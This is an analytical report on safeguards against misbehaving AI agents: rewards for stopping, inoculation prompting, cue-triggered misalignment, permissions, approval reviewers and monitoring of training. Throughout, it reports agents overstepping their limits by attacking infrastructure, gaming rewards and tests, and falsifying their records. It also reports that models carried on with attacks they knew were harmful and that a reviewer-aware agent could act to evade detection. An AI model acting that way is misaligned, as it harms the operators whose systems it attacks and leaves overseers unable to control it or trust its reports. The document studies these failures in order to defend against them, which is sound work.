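Suppose an agent earns *r* = 0.5 for correctly reporting a broken task and nothing for a false report. Continuing earns it an average of *p* = 0.2 if the task works and nothing if it is broken. An agent that sees a 50% chance that the task is broken can expect 0.25 for reporting it and 0.1 for continuing. At a 10% chance, it can expect 0.05 for reporting and 0.18 for continuing, so continuing is better. But if the company rewarded every report with 0.5, even false ones, the agent would do better to give up in both cases, and it would learn to quit whenever work got hard.

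The company therefore needs some tasks that it knows are broken. It can break them deliberately, as ImpossibleBench did, but a model might learn to recognize artificial faults and miss natural ones. For tasks like the 198 in ExploitGym that no OpenAI model had solved, perhaps nobody knows whether an agent is right to stop.

If a successful cheat still earns 1 and an honest report earns 0.5, the model gets more reward for cheating, so a reward for stopping works only alongside hardened environments or penalties. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how much its new graders help. Rewarding agents for stopping addresses a clear cause of the July attack, in which they rarely gave up, but how well it works on long tasks is still unknown.

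OpenAI is also building environments that train agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources and to stay within their original permissions when they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peer agents. These environments target specific failures from July, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

### Changing what a model learns from cheating

Some cheats will go undetected during training, so it would help if learning them didn't make a model worse in other ways. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by giving the model permission to take the shortcut during training. If emergent misalignment comes from a model learning that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, a model with permission should learn this less strongly.

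*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the cheating and giving the model varied safety training also worked in that experiment. The variety appears to matter, because when the safety training consisted of chat-like requests, misalignment disappeared in chat but up to 70% of it remained in agent tasks.

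Inoculation prompting doesn't stop models from learning to cheat, and it may make them learn sooner. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six versions of the instructions. The model learned to cheat with all six, and it learned soonest when asked to cheat. The versions that encouraged cheating also produced the most misalignment on the tests about disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, which is the opposite of what Anthropic found.

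This is weak evidence against the technique because most of the misalignment rates were low and uncertain. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that it was hard to conclude much from them. They also used a training setting that they later found tends to reduce misalignment, which would make any benefit harder to see.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious concern. They trained models on bad behavior, applied measures that are supposed to limit its effects, and then tested the models with and without a reminder of the training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, ran a similar test on models trained to give harmful advice. These are some of the results:

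| Model and measure | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chats | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, requests say the insecure code is for teaching | Similar teaching request | Near zero | 7.1% |
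| Qwen 7B, inoculation prompting | The inoculation prompt | 1.2% | 48.1% |

In the first row, mixing bad examples with good ones made GPT-4o look safe in ordinary conversation, but a coding template brought the bad behavior back. A company that tests a coding model mainly in chat could therefore miss a problem that appears during coding, the model's main use. The second row is more encouraging because 10,000 good examples removed nearly all of the effect, even with the cue.

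The 48.1% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the inoculation prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," is also a direct request to behave badly. Misaligned answers under harmless prompts are better evidence of a hidden problem. After similar training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when merely instructed to be truthful, while neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did.

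In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler, with an inoculation prompt about taking on unexpected characters. After training, the models almost never adopted this identity without the prompt. With the prompt, they adopted it in nearly all their answers to a question about their name. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the identity back. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, so small changes in wording can matter.

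Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would act as cues. They recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered and compared it with the average activity on the inoculated training examples. For Qwen 7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt produced, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. (A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.) For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. This method could help a company search for cues it wouldn't think of, but only if it knows which part of the training to compare against. The correlation also doesn't show that the similarity causes the bad behavior.

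All these experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used RL. Dubiński and colleagues tested two parts of that difference separately:

| Change in training | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 learns from its own answers instead of another model's | 21.6% → 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 also learns the written reasoning, not only the answers | 6.3% → 3.1% |

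RL normally has both features, which may explain why inoculation prompting worked better in Anthropic's experiment. But training models on their own answers didn't reliably help every model. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that inoculation prompting works better for behavior a model doesn't already associate strongly with evil, and reward hacking is a milder case than writing insecure code or posing as Hitler.

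There is a fair case for using inoculation prompting as a second line of defense in RL, after a company has done what it can to prevent cheating. To check that it worked, the company should test the model on coding and agent tasks that resemble the ones it cheated on, because good results on standard tests aren't enough.

### Teaching a model why

Another approach is to give a model reasons for good behavior and hope that it applies them to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior fell to about zero on a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas.

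This transfer is promising because giving advice is quite different from taking action. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. A company that judged its training by that test alone would have chosen a method that taught the model little beyond the test.

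In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was much less optimistic. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The May study and the December remark are compatible. The study shows that some training transfers further than other training, on particular tests and older models. The remark comes from people who study the company's models closely, but it is a broader and less detailed judgment about how such training usually turns out, so it doesn't show that the May methods failed.

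The May result doesn't settle whether a model trained to give good ethical advice will also leave a faulty test alone when it has been stuck on a coding task for six hours. Mythos 5 is a reason for caution, since it usually recognized an attack as harmful when asked directly and carried on with it anyway. Teaching a model the right principles may not help much if it finds reasons to ignore them during a task.

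### Permissions and approval

Training can fail without anyone knowing, so a company also needs limits that don't depend on how well the model behaves. The basic limit is to give an agent access only to what its task requires. An agent fixing a graphics driver needs the driver's code and a place to run it, but not the company's passwords or the program that scores its work.

Indirect internet access is easy to overlook. In July, OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared software installation service that did. Many workloads also shared a login for that service. OpenAI has since restricted outside connections to a short list of destinations and moved high-risk code into more isolated virtual machines. It has also put separate network controls around those machines, so that one failure shouldn't expose everything else.

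The harness and instructions also affect these risks. OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that its production setup could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. The technical report attributes this reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another. The published result also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions.

A 100-fold reduction can still leave substantial risk when agents run many times. If agents had attacked outside systems in 20% of runs, the reduction would bring that to 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000 runs. In July, a single request for help was enough to start the message board. Measures that work this well and take little effort are worth having, but a company still has to plan for the remaining cases.

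Agents should need approval for some actions. In Codex, OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

Catching most dangerous actions could be enough, because a long attack gives the reviewer many chances to detect it. If the reviewer caught 80% of dangerous actions and its mistakes were independent, it would miss all five actions in only about 1 in 3,000 sequences of five. Its mistakes probably aren't independent, since a model that accepts a bad excuse once is likely to accept it again. The test was also retrospective. The July agents weren't trying to evade this reviewer, and an agent with information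 about it might act differently.

People can't approve every step, so it is best to require their approval only for important changes, such as changes to training code, scoring programs, monitors and permissions. Approval helps only if people understand what they are approving, which depends on the habits of active checking described earlier. It also has to arrive through a channel that other agents can't write to, which was not true of the "GO" that one July agent took as permission.

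### Monitoring training as well as products

Before July, OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its main RL runs, but not the hacking tests in which the attack took place. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all RL training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the requirement applies whenever they can use tools.

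Monitoring is useful during training because agents can do damage then, as the first message board and the break-in attempts in May showed. It can also reveal a bad habit before thousands of rewarded attempts have strengthened it. If a monitor had flagged the rewarded break-ins when they occurred in the research model's training, staff could have fixed the tasks and perhaps produced a different model.

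Alerts help only if someone acts on them, and in June staff let the hacking tests continue. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing by default seems sensible because agents can do so much in a few hours. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

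Pausing training can considerably delay a company's work. OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company under commercial pressure may be less willing to pause for an ambiguous warning than for an attack that has already become public.

Monitoring also depends on reliable records. OpenAI found that the July agents had tried to falsify their records, but none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents also wrote very openly about these deceptions in their reasoning. This is encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring of current models, and it is another reason not to train them in ways that hide their reasoning.

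Research on AI control examines how a company can use a model safely even if the model is working against it. The proposals generally combine limited access with checks by other models and people, and rely as little as possible on the model's own account of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control among its safety measures, alongside training and safeguards during use.

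A monitoring system needs testing by people who are trying to defeat it, because a monitor that catches careless agents may miss one that tries to avoid detection. Exercises like the METR researcher's at Anthropic let a company find and fix weaknesses before a model can exploit them. Companies have to repeat these exercises as models improve, since a check that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.
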